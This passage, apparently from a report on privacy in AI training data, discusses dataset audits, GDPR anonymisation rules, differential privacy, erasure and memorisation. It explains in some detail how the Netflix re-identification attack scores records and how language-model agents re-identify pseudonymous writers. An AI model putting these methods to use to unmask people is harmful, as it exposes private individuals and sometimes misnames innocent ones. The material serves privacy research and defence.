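Even if a site refuses permission, people who build or download a dataset may still copy its images. Hong and colleagues note that robots.txt is not legally enforceable and that CommonPool's links predate many hosts' restrictions on AI. A developer of CommonPool's download tool told them that, for practical reasons, the tool does not check a site's current robots.txt file. It does skip individual images with tags that forbid copying. But a host that has blocked crawlers from its whole site may see no need to tag every image,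 in which case the tool will copy images the host has tried to protect.

In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, examined about 14,000 web domains behind C4 and two other large text datasets. It found that within a year, robots.txt restrictions came to cover about 5% of the text in C4 and 28% of the text from its most important actively maintained sources. Sites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of the text in C4, so a crawler that reads only robots.txt misses most written restrictions.

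These figures measure the wishes of site owners, who often want to protect their revenue or reduce the load on their servers. They reveal little about what the people described on the pages want. Consent can't be assumed for the rest of the text either, because many small sites have never had a robots.txt file written with AI in mind.

The file also works poorly for owners who want to refuse only some uses. Creative Commons warns that blocking tools of this kind treat all machine use alike, so a publisher trying to stop AI companies may also shut out archives and researchers. It has proposed additions to a planned internet standard for AI preferences that would let owners refuse AI uses without blocking uses in the public interest. There are also finer controls for individual pictures. The chip maker Nvidia, which trained a face generator on Flickr photos, suggested that users tag pictures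 "no_cv" to keep them out of computer-vision research. This brings the choice closer to the person pictured, but the photographer still adds the tag.

### What each side would accept as permission

Most defenders of free information think that publishing something on an open page permits its use for training. They may respect robots.txt as a courtesy, but Doctorow would let scrapers ignore a site's refusal when the public has a strong interest in the data. Hackers traditionally make an exception for confidential records, which would protect the leaked medical files and perhaps some OkCupid profiles, but not the Papa children's Halloween pictures, which their mother had posted openly.

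Privacy advocates would ask who gave permission and for what. Jeremy Gillula of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told CNN that researchers need explicit consent from the people whose faces are in the images, even when it is hard to get. Contextual integrity is less strict. It might allow the use of data without individual consent in a study that helps epilepsy patients, but probably not in a face-recognition contest using family snapshots.

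Supporters of sharing under conditions would let an institution decide for the millions of people in the data, provided that it answers to them and can enforce its terms. On this view, an open licence settles the copyright, and a trustee or public body decides the other questions. That could work for a photo archive that knows its contributors, but nobody has been similarly authorised to decide for the two managers whose phone numbers are on the designer's résumé.

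## Can personal data be removed before release?

If a curator could remove the two managers' phone numbers from a dataset, nobody would need to give permission on their behalf. The GDPR does not cover data that does not relate to an identifiable person, and anyone may publish it. But removing names is often not enough. Pseudonymisation replaces names and other identifiers with codes, but someone with additional information can still identify the people in the data. Anonymisation changes the data so that nobody can identify a person in it by means they are reasonably likely to use. In 2006, two American companies published pseudonymised data that they thought was anonymous.

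### AOL's search logs and Netflix's ratings

In August 2006, the internet company AOL posted its users' searches from March to May of that year for researchers. According to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006), the file held 21,011,340 new queries from 657,426 accounts. AOL had replaced each user name with a number, which kept all the searches from one account together. This made the file useful to researchers but also revealed who some users were.

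Reporters at The New York Times traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, through her searches for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, several people named Arnold, and homes in a particular subdivision. When a reporter read part of the list to her, she said, "Those are my searches," in a passage quoted in Schneier's *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (2006). AOL did not remove the names, addresses and Social Security numbers that other users had typed into the search box. In *AOL Screw-up Causes Search Data Spill*, a spokesman told eWEEK that the release was "obviously not appropriately vetted".

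That October, Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films. It gave contestants 100,480,507 dated ratings by 480,189 subscribers. Netflix said it had removed all identifying information, and that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find themselves in the data.

*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that this was wrong. Suppose an attacker knows a few films that the graphic designer rated, and roughly when. The attacker's program scores every record in the file by how well it matches this knowledge. Close ratings and dates raise the score, and obscure films count for more. A film's weight is one divided by the logarithm of the number of people who rated it, so a film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. The program reports a match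 only if the best score exceeds the second best by more than one and a half times the standard deviation of all the scores. This guards against false matches, which were a real risk because Netflix had published the records of only about an eighth of its subscribers.

The method singled out 99% of records using eight ratings, even with two of them completely wrong and dates off by up to two weeks. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough. An attacker needs so little because each fact rules out many people. Nineteen yes-or-no answers that each halve the candidates are enough to pick one subscriber out of 480,189. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) point out in a later essay, *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, that 33 such answers are enough for the whole world's population. Publishers used to protect data by making a few columns vaguer, such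 as by giving a birth year instead of a birth date. That fails when the file has hundreds of facts about each person, because almost any handful of those facts can identify them.

The percentages apply only if the attacker already knows some of the person's ratings. To find out how often that happens, the researchers used the Internet Movie Database, where people rate films under their own names. According to an editor's note in KDnuggets (2007), a data-mining newsletter, they tried a few dozen users and found strong matches for two. The editor concluded that the method might expose very few people. Narayanan and Shmatikov reply that a publisher should ask whether the data could harm any subscriber, not whether it would bother the average one. The matched records revealed the users' apparent political views, which they had not published. The damage also lasts, since someone whose film history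 is known can't discuss the same films under a new nickname without revealing who she is.

### Re-identification by language models

Netflix's ratings came in a table, which a program could compare column by column. To identify who wrote a forum post, an investigator had to read it, infer the writer's job and town, and search for people who fit, which could take hours for each person. That work helped protect the designer when she wrote about her epilepsy under a nickname, but language models can now do most of it.

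*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and handles, and gave the result to a model that could search the web. The model named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. In a separate test, the researchers adapted the Netflix method to written posts and compared it with a series of language-model steps. When 99% of the claimed matches had to be right, the Netflix method linked 0.1% of accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile and the language models linked 45.1%.

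People who link to their LinkedIn profiles probably reveal more about themselves than people who use a nickname to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their method would therefore identify a smaller share of ordinary pseudonymous users. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to stay about the same. If so, a larger share of the names the method produces would be wrong, because there would be fewer correct ones.

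In December 2025, Anthropic published interviews with 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, about their use of AI, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 scientists who had discussed published work and linked six of them to specific publications. Some of these were theses, which have only one author. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic thus defended the release on grounds of consent and conceded that the data was not anonymous. Li notes that one group of participants had also been promised, in the script for their group, that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them.

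*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Nobody outside Anthropic can check how many matches were missed, so Wen and Li also built a test with known answers. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users answer strangers' questions, collected facts from websites these people had linked to, and had a model write invented interviews based on those facts. The five best model configurations correctly named 47% to 48% of the people. These rates are far above 3.4% partly because everyone in the test had a public web presence, so neither figure applies to the general population.

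Three models whose weights anyone can download named 15% to 28% of the people without searching the web. They relied on what they had learned in training, so datasets released or scraped earlier can supply the additional information that identifies people in a new one. Models also name the wrong people. When the right name appeared in the search results but the model gave another answer, it named a specific unrelated person 82% of the time.

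### What EU law counts as anonymous

For data to count as anonymous under the GDPR, the chance of identifying someone need only be insignificant in practice, given the time, cost, technology and additional information available. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* on whose ability to identify people counts. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from people affected by a bank's collapse and passed them to a consultancy with codes in place of names. The SRB could match the codes to people, while the consultancy had only the coded comments.

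The Court took what lawyers call a relative approach. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. The SRB still lost on the duty to tell people who would receive their data. The comments were personal data for the SRB when it collected them, so it had to name the recipient, whether or not the recipient could identify the people who wrote them.

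The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) apply this approach. The board adopted them in July 2026 as a draft, and the public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). They set out three criteria:

- **No record isolation.** The data contains no combination of details that is unique to one person. Most Netflix records fail this, since almost nobody else rated the same films on the same dates.
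- **No linkage.** Nobody can match a record to information about the same person elsewhere, as Narayanan and Shmatikov did with the film database.
- **No inference.** Nobody can use the data to learn something about an identifiable person that could affect that person's rights or interests and that depends on their own records. A bank that learns from old loans which kinds of customer default, and then turns down a new applicant, does not break this rule, because the applicant was never in the data.

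A dataset that meets all three criteria is safely anonymous. One that fails any of them may still be anonymous, but its publisher has to investigate further and, above all, check whether someone could single out a person.

The relative approach helps a hospital that sends coded records to one research institute, because the hospital can examine whether that institute could identify the patients. It helps little when a curator publishes a dataset openly, because the EDPB tells publishers to consider everyone who will have access, which may include investigative journalists, neighbours and criminals. The EDPB also warns publishers not to assume that recipients will have no motive to identify people. It does not treat a contractual ban on re-identification as equivalent to a legal prohibition, so a licence term would not make an open dataset anonymous.

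The guidelines also require a publisher to treat a whole dataset as containing personal data if anonymisation fails for some of the people in it, unless the publisher handles the parts separately. A single readable résumé among billions of images is enough to trigger this requirement. The board expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper and faster, and notes that data that was once anonymous can become personal again. A curator can reassess a file on its own server, but that does little about copies that strangers have already downloaded.

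### The audit of CommonPool

CommonPool's curators wrote that the dataset very likely contained sensitive data, and they blurred faces by default to reduce the harm. Hong and colleagues checked how much personal information remained. The full dataset's 12.8 billion images were too many to look through, so in April 2025 they downloaded the small version, a random 0.1% of the whole (12.8 million samples). They used software to read text inside the images, searched this text and the captions for signs of personal information, and inspected the results.

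Researchers found images in CommonPool of credit cards with names and security codes, driver's licences, passports, birth certificates and Social Security numbers. One Social Security number was in a military document that a social media account in the same person's name seemed to have uploaded. CommonPool's copy came from a different image host, so deleting the original post would not have removed it. Another image showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with a caption giving the child's full name and condition. In 142 samples, the text linked a full name to a person's religion, race, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Many of these images came from news sites, including one of a high-school student who had given an interview about attending a queer event.

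About 102,000 images in the small version also carried location tags from cameras. The auditors re-examined 5,000 of them and found precise coordinates in 28.6%, and about 6% of those also included a full name.

To find résumés, the auditors searched for words such as "curriculum vitae" and downloaded 3,634 matching images. They discarded illegible pages, obvious fakes and images that were not résumés, which left 805. They then looked for each person online and kept the 168 résumés that matched a LinkedIn profile or similar source on at least three points, such as job title, city and university.

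The small version is a thousandth of the pool, so its 168 résumés suggest about 168,000 in the whole pool. The count would differ somewhat in another random sample, typically by about its square root, here 13. An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends roughly twice that far in each direction. Hong and colleagues made several estimates, each adding a chance of error, so they widened the interval to about two and a half times 13, or 32, on each side. That gives 136 to 200 résumés in the sample and 136,000 to 200,000 in the pool. The published figure, "at least 136,000", is the bottom of this range.

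The estimate counts images, not people, and 20 of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image host. It is conservative in other ways, because the search used English words and missed people without a public profile. Without the online check, the same calculation would give about 805,000.

### What a face detector misses

SCRFD, the face detector used to blur faces in CommonPool, found 90.53% of the faces in the curators' own test. A detector with that recall would miss 94.7 million faces in a collection of one billion. Amazon's commercial detector, with a recall of 93.75%, would miss 62.5 million, and even a detector with a recall of 99.9% would miss one million.

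To measure how often SCRFD missed faces, Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's detector on 100,000 random CommonPool images. They examined the 1,445 images in which it found a face and SCRFD found none. Of these, 854 contained real human faces, and the rest were drawings or false alarms. At that rate, the pool has about 109 million images with human faces in which SCRFD found none. Allowing for sampling error, the range is 100 to 119 million, and they again published the lower end.

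Most of the missed faces cover less than 400 square pixels, roughly 20 by 20, and are hard to recognise, so this number overstates the problem. But some are large and clear, and 52 of the 854 images came with a name. If that share holds across the pool, between six and seven million images combine an unblurred face with a name. The estimate leaves out faces that both detectors missed.

A better detector would be worth using, since models trained on blurred images did about as well in the curators' tests as models trained on the originals. It would not anonymise the pool, though, because the curators did not filter captions for names or contact details.

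### How text filters work

Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, is a typical text filter. The CommonPool auditors used it to find personal information, and Wen and Li used it to remove names and other identifiers. Presidio combines pattern matching, which the Apertus team also used, with name recognition. The pattern for an American Social Security number, for example, is three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits. Name recognition uses a model trained on labelled text to classify "Jordan" as a person or a country based on the surrounding words.

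Both methods make mistakes. Presidio mistook random strings of digits for bank account and identity numbers. It found names in 1.3 million captions in the small version of CommonPool, but the auditors had to remove cartoon characters and historical figures by hand. If a curator deletes every name, a model trained on the captions can't learn what any president looks like. To keep the names of public figures, the filter has to distinguish them from private people. Keyword searches are just as imprecise. Deleting all 3,634 images that matched the auditors' résumé search would have removed about three and a half other images for every real résumé.

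Even without a name, a person's job, the length of time she has held it and a project she worked on can identify her. Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 of their invented interviews, all of which at least one model had solved. They report the average accuracy of twelve model configurations after each:

| Treatment of the text | Average share of people identified |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 75.1% |
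| Presidio masks names and similar items | 62.0% |
| Presidio, followed by paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| A model trained on earlier attacks deletes identifying passages | 35.1% |
| Plausible false details replace true ones | 34.2% |

Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters, which left most of the clues in place, and the best configuration still identified 85.3% of the people. Replacing details with false ones worked better, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details also make the data less useful, since a researcher studying how architects use AI needs accurate occupations. Telling the models to respect privacy cut accuracy further, to 21.6%, but the publisher of a dataset can't control what instructions an attacker gives.

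Hong and colleagues also cite research suggesting that when a developer removes some personal information from training data, a model may memorise other personal information that remains. This may be because models tend to retain unusual records, and removing the most unusual ones makes others stand out. Developers who filter their data therefore still need to test the trained model.

Filtering still offers some protection, since a thief who searches a dataset for Social Security numbers will find fewer if the curator has deleted most of them. Narayanan and Shmatikov grant that removing identifiers can "keep honest people honest", for instance by sparing employees the temptation to look someone up. But a partial clean-up does not take a dataset outside the GDPR, so the curator must still comply with it. Narayanan and Shmatikov want publishers to have to prove that nobody can link their data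 to people, so that critics don't have to break each release to show that it was unsafe.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a kind of proof by setting a mathematical limit on how much any one person's records can affect the output. The EDPB suggests a similar comparison to test for inference, using two versions of the output, one of them made without a particular person's records. If an observer can draw the same conclusion about her from both, the conclusion did not come from her data.

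Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset without the designer's record. Let M be a procedure that involves some randomness, such as training a model, and S any set of possible results. M is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. Pr means probability, and e is about 2.718. The Greek letter δ (delta) is a small allowance for outcomes in which the main limit fails. The other letter, ε (epsilon), sets how much one record may change the probability of any result. If both were zero, each result would be equally likely with or without the designer, and the model could learn nothing from anyone.

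Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that the designer's page was in the training data and then studies the finished model. Leaving δ aside, the attacker's estimate can rise to at most 2.7% if ε is 1, and to 6.9% if ε is 2. If ε is 16, the attacker could become almost certain. According to Narayanan and Shmatikov, researchers usually consider a value around 1 acceptable, and an early Apple system used 16 per day. They call this "differential privacy theater". Readers therefore can't judge how well a system protects people just because it is called differentially private.

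To train a model this way, a developer calculates how each record would change the model's weights, caps the size of that change and adds random noise to the total. The noise hides the contribution of any single record, but it also hides some of what the developer wants the model to learn. Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters released in September 2025, from scratch with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. It reported that the model performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. A university that wants to train on medical notes might accept that loss of performance, but a company that competes on its models' ability probably would not.

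The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. If three image hosts have copies of the designer's résumé and the text of each copy enters a different sequence, the limit on their combined effect is the single-record factor cubed. With an ε of 2, the limit rises from about 7 to about 400. The model can therefore learn a fact that appears in many sequences. This is useful if the fact is the capital of France, but harmful if it is an address that people-search sites have copied a hundred times.

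Differential privacy in training protects people from what a model might reveal. It does not change the training data, so it does not directly help a curator who wants to publish the records, as CommonPool's curators did.

### Synthetic data

A curator can instead train a generator on the real records and publish only what it produces. This synthetic data might describe invented patients whose ages, diagnoses and treatments are related in the same way as those of real patients. Researchers can share it and use it to build software, and no row has to correspond to an actual person.

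Synthetic data can still reveal a real person's data. A generator that has memorised a patient's record may reproduce it almost exactly. The EDPB treats synthetic data much like AI models, since both represent patterns in the original information. Someone who already knows a few facts about a person may be able to query the synthetic data and learn something new about them. If what they learn depends on that person's own records and could affect that person, the data fails the inference test.

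In Wen and Li's interviews, a model invented every answer but built them from facts about real people, and other models could then name nearly half of those people. This shows that invented text can identify someone and attribute to them things they never said. The interviews are an extreme case because the researchers included such facts on purpose, so the result does not show how safe ordinary synthetic data is. Wen and Li decided not to publish the interviews and plan to let other researchers run tests on them under controlled access.

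A developer can train a synthetic data generator with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what the output reveals about any one record. The noise tends to blur rare cases, because the method hides patterns that depend on one or two people. Synthetic records made this way may be good enough for testing hospital software or studying a common illness but useless for studying a disease with a dozen known patients.

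Synthetic web data poses a further problem because its generator has to be trained on real pages. A synthetic version of CommonPool could keep strangers from downloading the designer's résumé, but its curators would still have to scrape the résumé first and would need a legal ground under the GDPR to do so.

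## Can a release be undone?

If filters miss someone's personal data, the curator can still withdraw the dataset. That stops new downloads from the official source, but by then other people may have copied the data, built new datasets from it or trained models on it. All of this had happened to LAION-5B, the predecessor of CommonPool, by the time LAION, the German nonprofit that built it, took it down in December 2023. The dataset was a list of more than 5.85 billion image links with captions, taken from Common Crawl.

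### LAION-5B's withdrawal and reissue

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 1,008 working links in LAION-5B to known or likely images of child sexual abuse. LAION (2023) withdrew the dataset at once, though it stressed that its datasets offer only links and no images. LAION (2024) reports that it took down every accessible copy and derived dataset it knew of, and urged everyone else to delete theirs or remove the suspect links. It could not compel anyone to do so, and eight months after the withdrawal it was still urging laboratories that used the old version to switch to a new one.

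To clean the dataset, LAION used hashes, which are short codes that identify files. In early 2023, it had computed a hash for every image to stop anyone from swapping in a different picture. Two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, supplied 16.2 million hashes of known abuse material. LAION compared these and further hashes from Thiel with its own, and removed 2,236 matching links without opening any of them.

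LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead. The limit covers only material that the organisations already knew about, since an unreported image matches no hash. Ordinary personal data is harder to remove this way because nobody keeps a comparable list of résumés or hospital photographs. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch found and sent LAION 399 links that it thought exposed children's private information. LAION could confirm this for only some of the links but removed them all.

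LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024 with 5.5 billion entries. Applicants have to state their affiliation and agree to use the dataset for research, so LAION will have a better idea of whom to notify if there is another problem.

People with old copies or derived datasets can compare them with the new version and delete whatever it leaves out. Someone could also use this comparison to find the abuse images, but LAION removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time, so the 2,236 entries for those images are hard to pick out. If a curator deleted only the rows of people who had complained, anyone with both versions could list exactly those rows.

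The reissue did not change the models that developers had already trained on the original. According to Hong and colleagues, the developers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen, image generators with millions of users, all disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* concludes that popular generators had been trained directly on the abuse images. Thiel's report made recommendations for altering such models and for the sites that host them, but LAION did not control the models or the sites.

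LAION's reissue did not remove any links from CommonPool, a separate dataset built from the same web archive. CommonPool's curators acknowledge that the two datasets overlap substantially, so a link that LAION removed can stay in CommonPool until they remove it too.

### When the links stop working

The leaked medical records in LAION-5B were photographs of a San Francisco artist who goes by Lapine. She found them in September 2022 through Have I Been Trained, a site that searches the dataset. Her doctor had taken them, and she had explicitly refused permission to share them, according to PetaPixel's *Shocked Artist Finds Private Medical Photos in AI Training Data Set* (2022). The LAION-5B creator who held the hosting website responsible argued that the curators "are not hosting any of these images". A commentary in The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample* similarly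 argued that the photographs would not have ended up in the dataset if they had been kept offline, as they should have been.

The creator is right that LAION could not delete a file from someone else's server, but LAION could have deleted the row in its own dataset that linked users to the picture.

Hong and colleagues measured how fast links in CommonPool fail. Every link worked when the curators built the dataset in March 2023. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the small version, or 2.7 million, no longer produced an image. At that rate, about half the links would still work in 2029.

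Few of these failures can be traced to a person who wanted a picture removed. About 35% were dead links. In another 19%, the server refused access. Some of those images still opened by hand, so the site had probably blocked the download script without removing the picture. More than half of the failed links led to websites from which nothing in the sample could still be downloaded. The largest of these websites now shows a login page.

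Link failures also do not reliably help the people who most need them. Links failed slightly more often than average if the caption mentioned a credit card or Social Security number, but substantially less often if it mentioned a résumé. This may be because many of the résumés are on large hosting platforms, which rarely disappear.

Copies downloaded before a dataset is withdrawn still exist, and users can pass them on, as the MegaFace team did with Yahoo's Flickr photographs. Hugging Face counted half a million downloads of CommonPool and its sister datasets in October 2024 alone.

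### Erasure and notice under the GDPR

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have a controller erase their personal data on any of several grounds. The most useful grounds for scraped data are that the controller processed it unlawfully, no longer needs it, or has no overriding reason to continue after the person has objected. Exceptions include freedom of expression and research that erasure would seriously impair. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which deals with AI models, notes that data-protection authorities can also order erasure without a request.

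Article 19 also requires a controller that erases data to tell each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must name those recipients if the data subject asks. If the controller made the data public, Article 17 requires it to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to inform other controllers that the data subject wants their links and copies erased.

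Suppose the graphic designer asks a curator bound by the GDPR to erase her résumé from a dataset. If the curator gave the files only to approved applicants, it can write to all of them. If anyone could download the dataset, the curator may know the number of downloads but not who made them, and can plausibly claim that notifying each recipient is impossible. The exception is therefore easiest to use for the most open releases, which also tend to be copied the most.

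The curator could still publish a notice or a corrected version. It could also publish the hash of the résumé image, which would let people with an exact copy find and delete it without showing the picture to anyone else. These measures work only if recipients check for notices and act on them. A malicious recipient could also use the hash to identify the picture somebody wanted removed.

A laboratory that received the résumé may have passed it to others, and it then has a duty to notify them too. The EDPB thinks Article 19 may require the developer of a model to notify a company that uses it. If a recipient is, for instance, anonymous or outside the GDPR's reach, anyone it passed the résumé to may never hear of the request.

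### Opt-out tools

Before the designer can ask for her résumé to be removed, she has to know that it is in the dataset. LAION-5B's curators offered a tool that searched for images by text description. They presented it as a way for people to find their own data and then ask LAION or the hosting site to remove it. Hong and colleagues point out that strangers could use the same tool to gather information about someone else. The public version has since gone offline, although its code is still available. Hugging Face works with the tool Spawning, which lets people search CommonPool and remove their information from it.

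Such tools can work for a person who suspects that a particular picture has leaked, as Lapine's case shows. They are much less useful to the designer's two former managers, who would have to guess that a former employee's résumé contains their phone numbers. The caption a tool searches may also mention only the designer. Hong and colleagues do not regard such opt-outs as meaningful consent, because the people affected have to discover the problem and do the work of opting out. Even a successful request changes only the version that the curator controls.

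A request is more effective before release, since nobody else has a copy yet. The EDPB suggests that developers leave a reasonable time between collecting a training dataset and using it, so that people can exercise their rights. It also suggests letting people opt out in advance without giving a reason. A curator could apply the same idea to a release by announcing the dataset and making it searchable for a few months before publishing it. Most of the people in it would still never hear of the announcement, so organisations such as Human Rights Watch would probably have to do much of the searching for them.

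### How much personal data models retain

Recent measurements of how much personal data survives in trained models differ widely. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, found some of the highest rates. They located email addresses, IP addresses and American phone numbers in The Pile and confirmed 483 of them by hand. They tested whether models trained on The Pile would reproduce each item exactly when given the text that came before it. The largest model, Pythia-6.9b, reproduced 13.6% of the items, and the smallest reproduced 2.7%. The largest model reproduced almost a fifth of the email addresses but 3% to 5% of the phone numbers.

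In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of this kind count good guesses as memorization. They tested three multilingual models on email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. In most of these cases, the preceding text contained strong clues, such as the name from which the address was formed or a fax number that differed from the phone number by one or two digits. When they counted only cases without such clues, the success rate fell to nearly zero.

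Such clues may account for part of the 13.6%, because Subramani and colleagues did not control for them. It is unclear how much, since the two teams used different models and data. The clues matter for erasure because if a model can infer an address from a person's name and employer, so can a stranger, and deleting the training record would not prevent either.

Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, took the perspective of a person who wants to be forgotten. She tested whether 15 models, with between 410 million and 70 billion parameters, rated true facts about 200 people as more likely than false alternatives. The models retained more about people with a larger web presence, and larger models retained more than smaller ones. A freelance designer is therefore less exposed than a politician, but she becomes more exposed with each site that copies her details.

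These results are hard to extend to the leading models of 2026. Subramani and colleagues, like Luo and colleagues, chose older open models with public training data so that they could check whether a record was in it. The companies with the strongest models seldom allow this check. Two of the three papers found that larger models retain more, which is concerning, but developers may also now filter their data better.

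### Does a model contain personal data?

If a model contains personal data, the GDPR applies to the model itself, and people can demand that its owner erase their data from it. *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a discussion paper published in July 2024 by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, argues that language models contain no personal data. Instead of storing the name "Mia Müller", a model splits it into fragments called tokens ("M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller") and learns how often one token follows another in a given context. In the regulator's view, this is information about language, not about a person. The regulator also argues that tokens don't point to a particular person or that person's property, unlike the IP addresses and vehicle numbers that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data.

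The paper acknowledges that researchers have made models reproduce training data. It argues that such attacks take too much skill, time and money, and may be illegal in Germany, so they do not count as means that people are reasonably likely to use. On this view, people can ask a chatbot's operator to correct or erase what goes into the system and what comes out, but they have no claim on the model, and a company may lawfully use a model even if its developer broke the law in training it. In support, the paper cites Denmark's regulator, which compared a model to a statistical report in 2023.

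The argument about tokens would also imply that the designer's résumé contains no personal data, because no single letter in it is about her. The letters in order are about her, and a model that can put the fragments back in order can disclose the same information. The argument about effort is better, but it is weakest for released datasets. The Hamburg regulator says that an attacker needs the training data to tell a real record from an invented one, and that developers rarely publish it. If a curator has released the dataset, anyone can make the comparison, as Subramani and colleagues did with The Pile.

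The EDPB rejected the general claim in December 2024, when it answered questions from the Irish regulator in Opinion 28/2024. It considers that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never meant the model to produce it. Some models cannot be anonymous at all, such as one that a developer has trained to imitate a particular person's voice. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it meets two conditions:

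- The chance that someone could extract the personal data of people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant.
- The chance that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident, is also insignificant.

Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data, given all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities decide case by case, based on the developer's documentation. Passing a test against a known attack counts only as evidence of resistance to that attack. An authority may demand more of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use.

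This is a demanding standard, because a model that has reliably memorised even one person's phone number fails it. A developer whose model reproduced email addresses as often as Pythia-6.9b did would have trouble meeting it. A model like those Luo and colleagues tested might do better, but its developer would still have to show that the few remaining successes were guesses.

Germany's federal regulator has since moved closer to the EDPB's position than to the Hamburg regulator's. When announcing a public consultation, the BfDI (2025) stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. The law firm VISCHER takes a position between the two in *Language models with and without personal data*, arguing that a model contains only the few personal details it memorised because they occurred often, and that retrieving them requires the right prompt.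 This fits Staufer's finding about web presence well. But on this view, whether a model contains personal data depends on how likely someone is to use the right prompt, which is hard to establish for a model that anyone can run.

### Unlearning, retraining and output filters

If a model contains personal data, its developer can try to remove the data. According to the EDPB, an authority that finds unlawful processing may order the developer to erase part of a dataset. If that is not possible, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided the measure is proportionate. In judging proportionality, the authority may consider whether the developer could retrain the model instead.

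Retraining is the most thorough remedy. The developer deletes the record from the dataset and trains a new model. The new model cannot learn anything from that record, but it may learn the same facts from duplicates, such as the copies of the designer's résumé on other image hosts. Retraining a large model for every request would be far too expensive, so a developer would more plausibly collect requests and apply them when it trains its next model. People would then have to wait for that model, and the old one would retain whatever it had learned from their records.

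Unlearning takes less computation than retraining. The developer adjusts the weights of an existing model so that it no longer produces certain information, and tries to leave its other abilities intact. Staufer notes that existing methods require the developer to know what the model should forget, but a person who asks for erasure usually cannot tell what the model has retained. Researchers also dispute whether unlearning removes information or only makes it harder to reach. *TULIP* (2026), which concerns a targeted form of unlearning, cites a paper from the same year titled "Unlearning isn't deletion". *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether people can recover private information after unlearning.

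An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it, without changing the model's weights. A developer can add a name to the filter within minutes, which makes this the fastest remedy. However, the developer has to keep a list of the people who asked to be forgotten, and a user may get round the filter by rephrasing the question. The EDPB accepts that such measures can make a query less likely to produce personal data, but notes that they may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model.

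All three remedies work best if the developer runs the model on its own servers, because it can then replace the model or its filter for every user at once. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can only offer a corrected version and hope that they install it. The Apertus team is in this position with the filter it updates every six months. Anyone may keep the old weights, run them without the filter and share them. Differential privacy partly avoids the problem, but a developer cannot add it after training.

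For the designer, a closed model is therefore easier to correct than an open one, though she has to trust the company to do it. Researchers could check the correction in an open model, but its developer cannot ensure that everyone gets it.

### Does the harm fade with time?

Defenders of open release can reply that an imperfect remedy is good enough, because old data loses its value as people move and change jobs, and models never reproduce most of the records they learned from.

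The first claim is true of some data. An old phone number may now belong to someone else, and as links fail, each new download of CommonPool contains fewer of the original pictures. But birth dates and Social Security numbers do not expire, and a photograph of a medical condition can embarrass someone decades later. Developers also keep using old data. The half million downloads in October 2024 were of data whose newest pages were about two years old, and the tobacco companies' files still circulate as training data.

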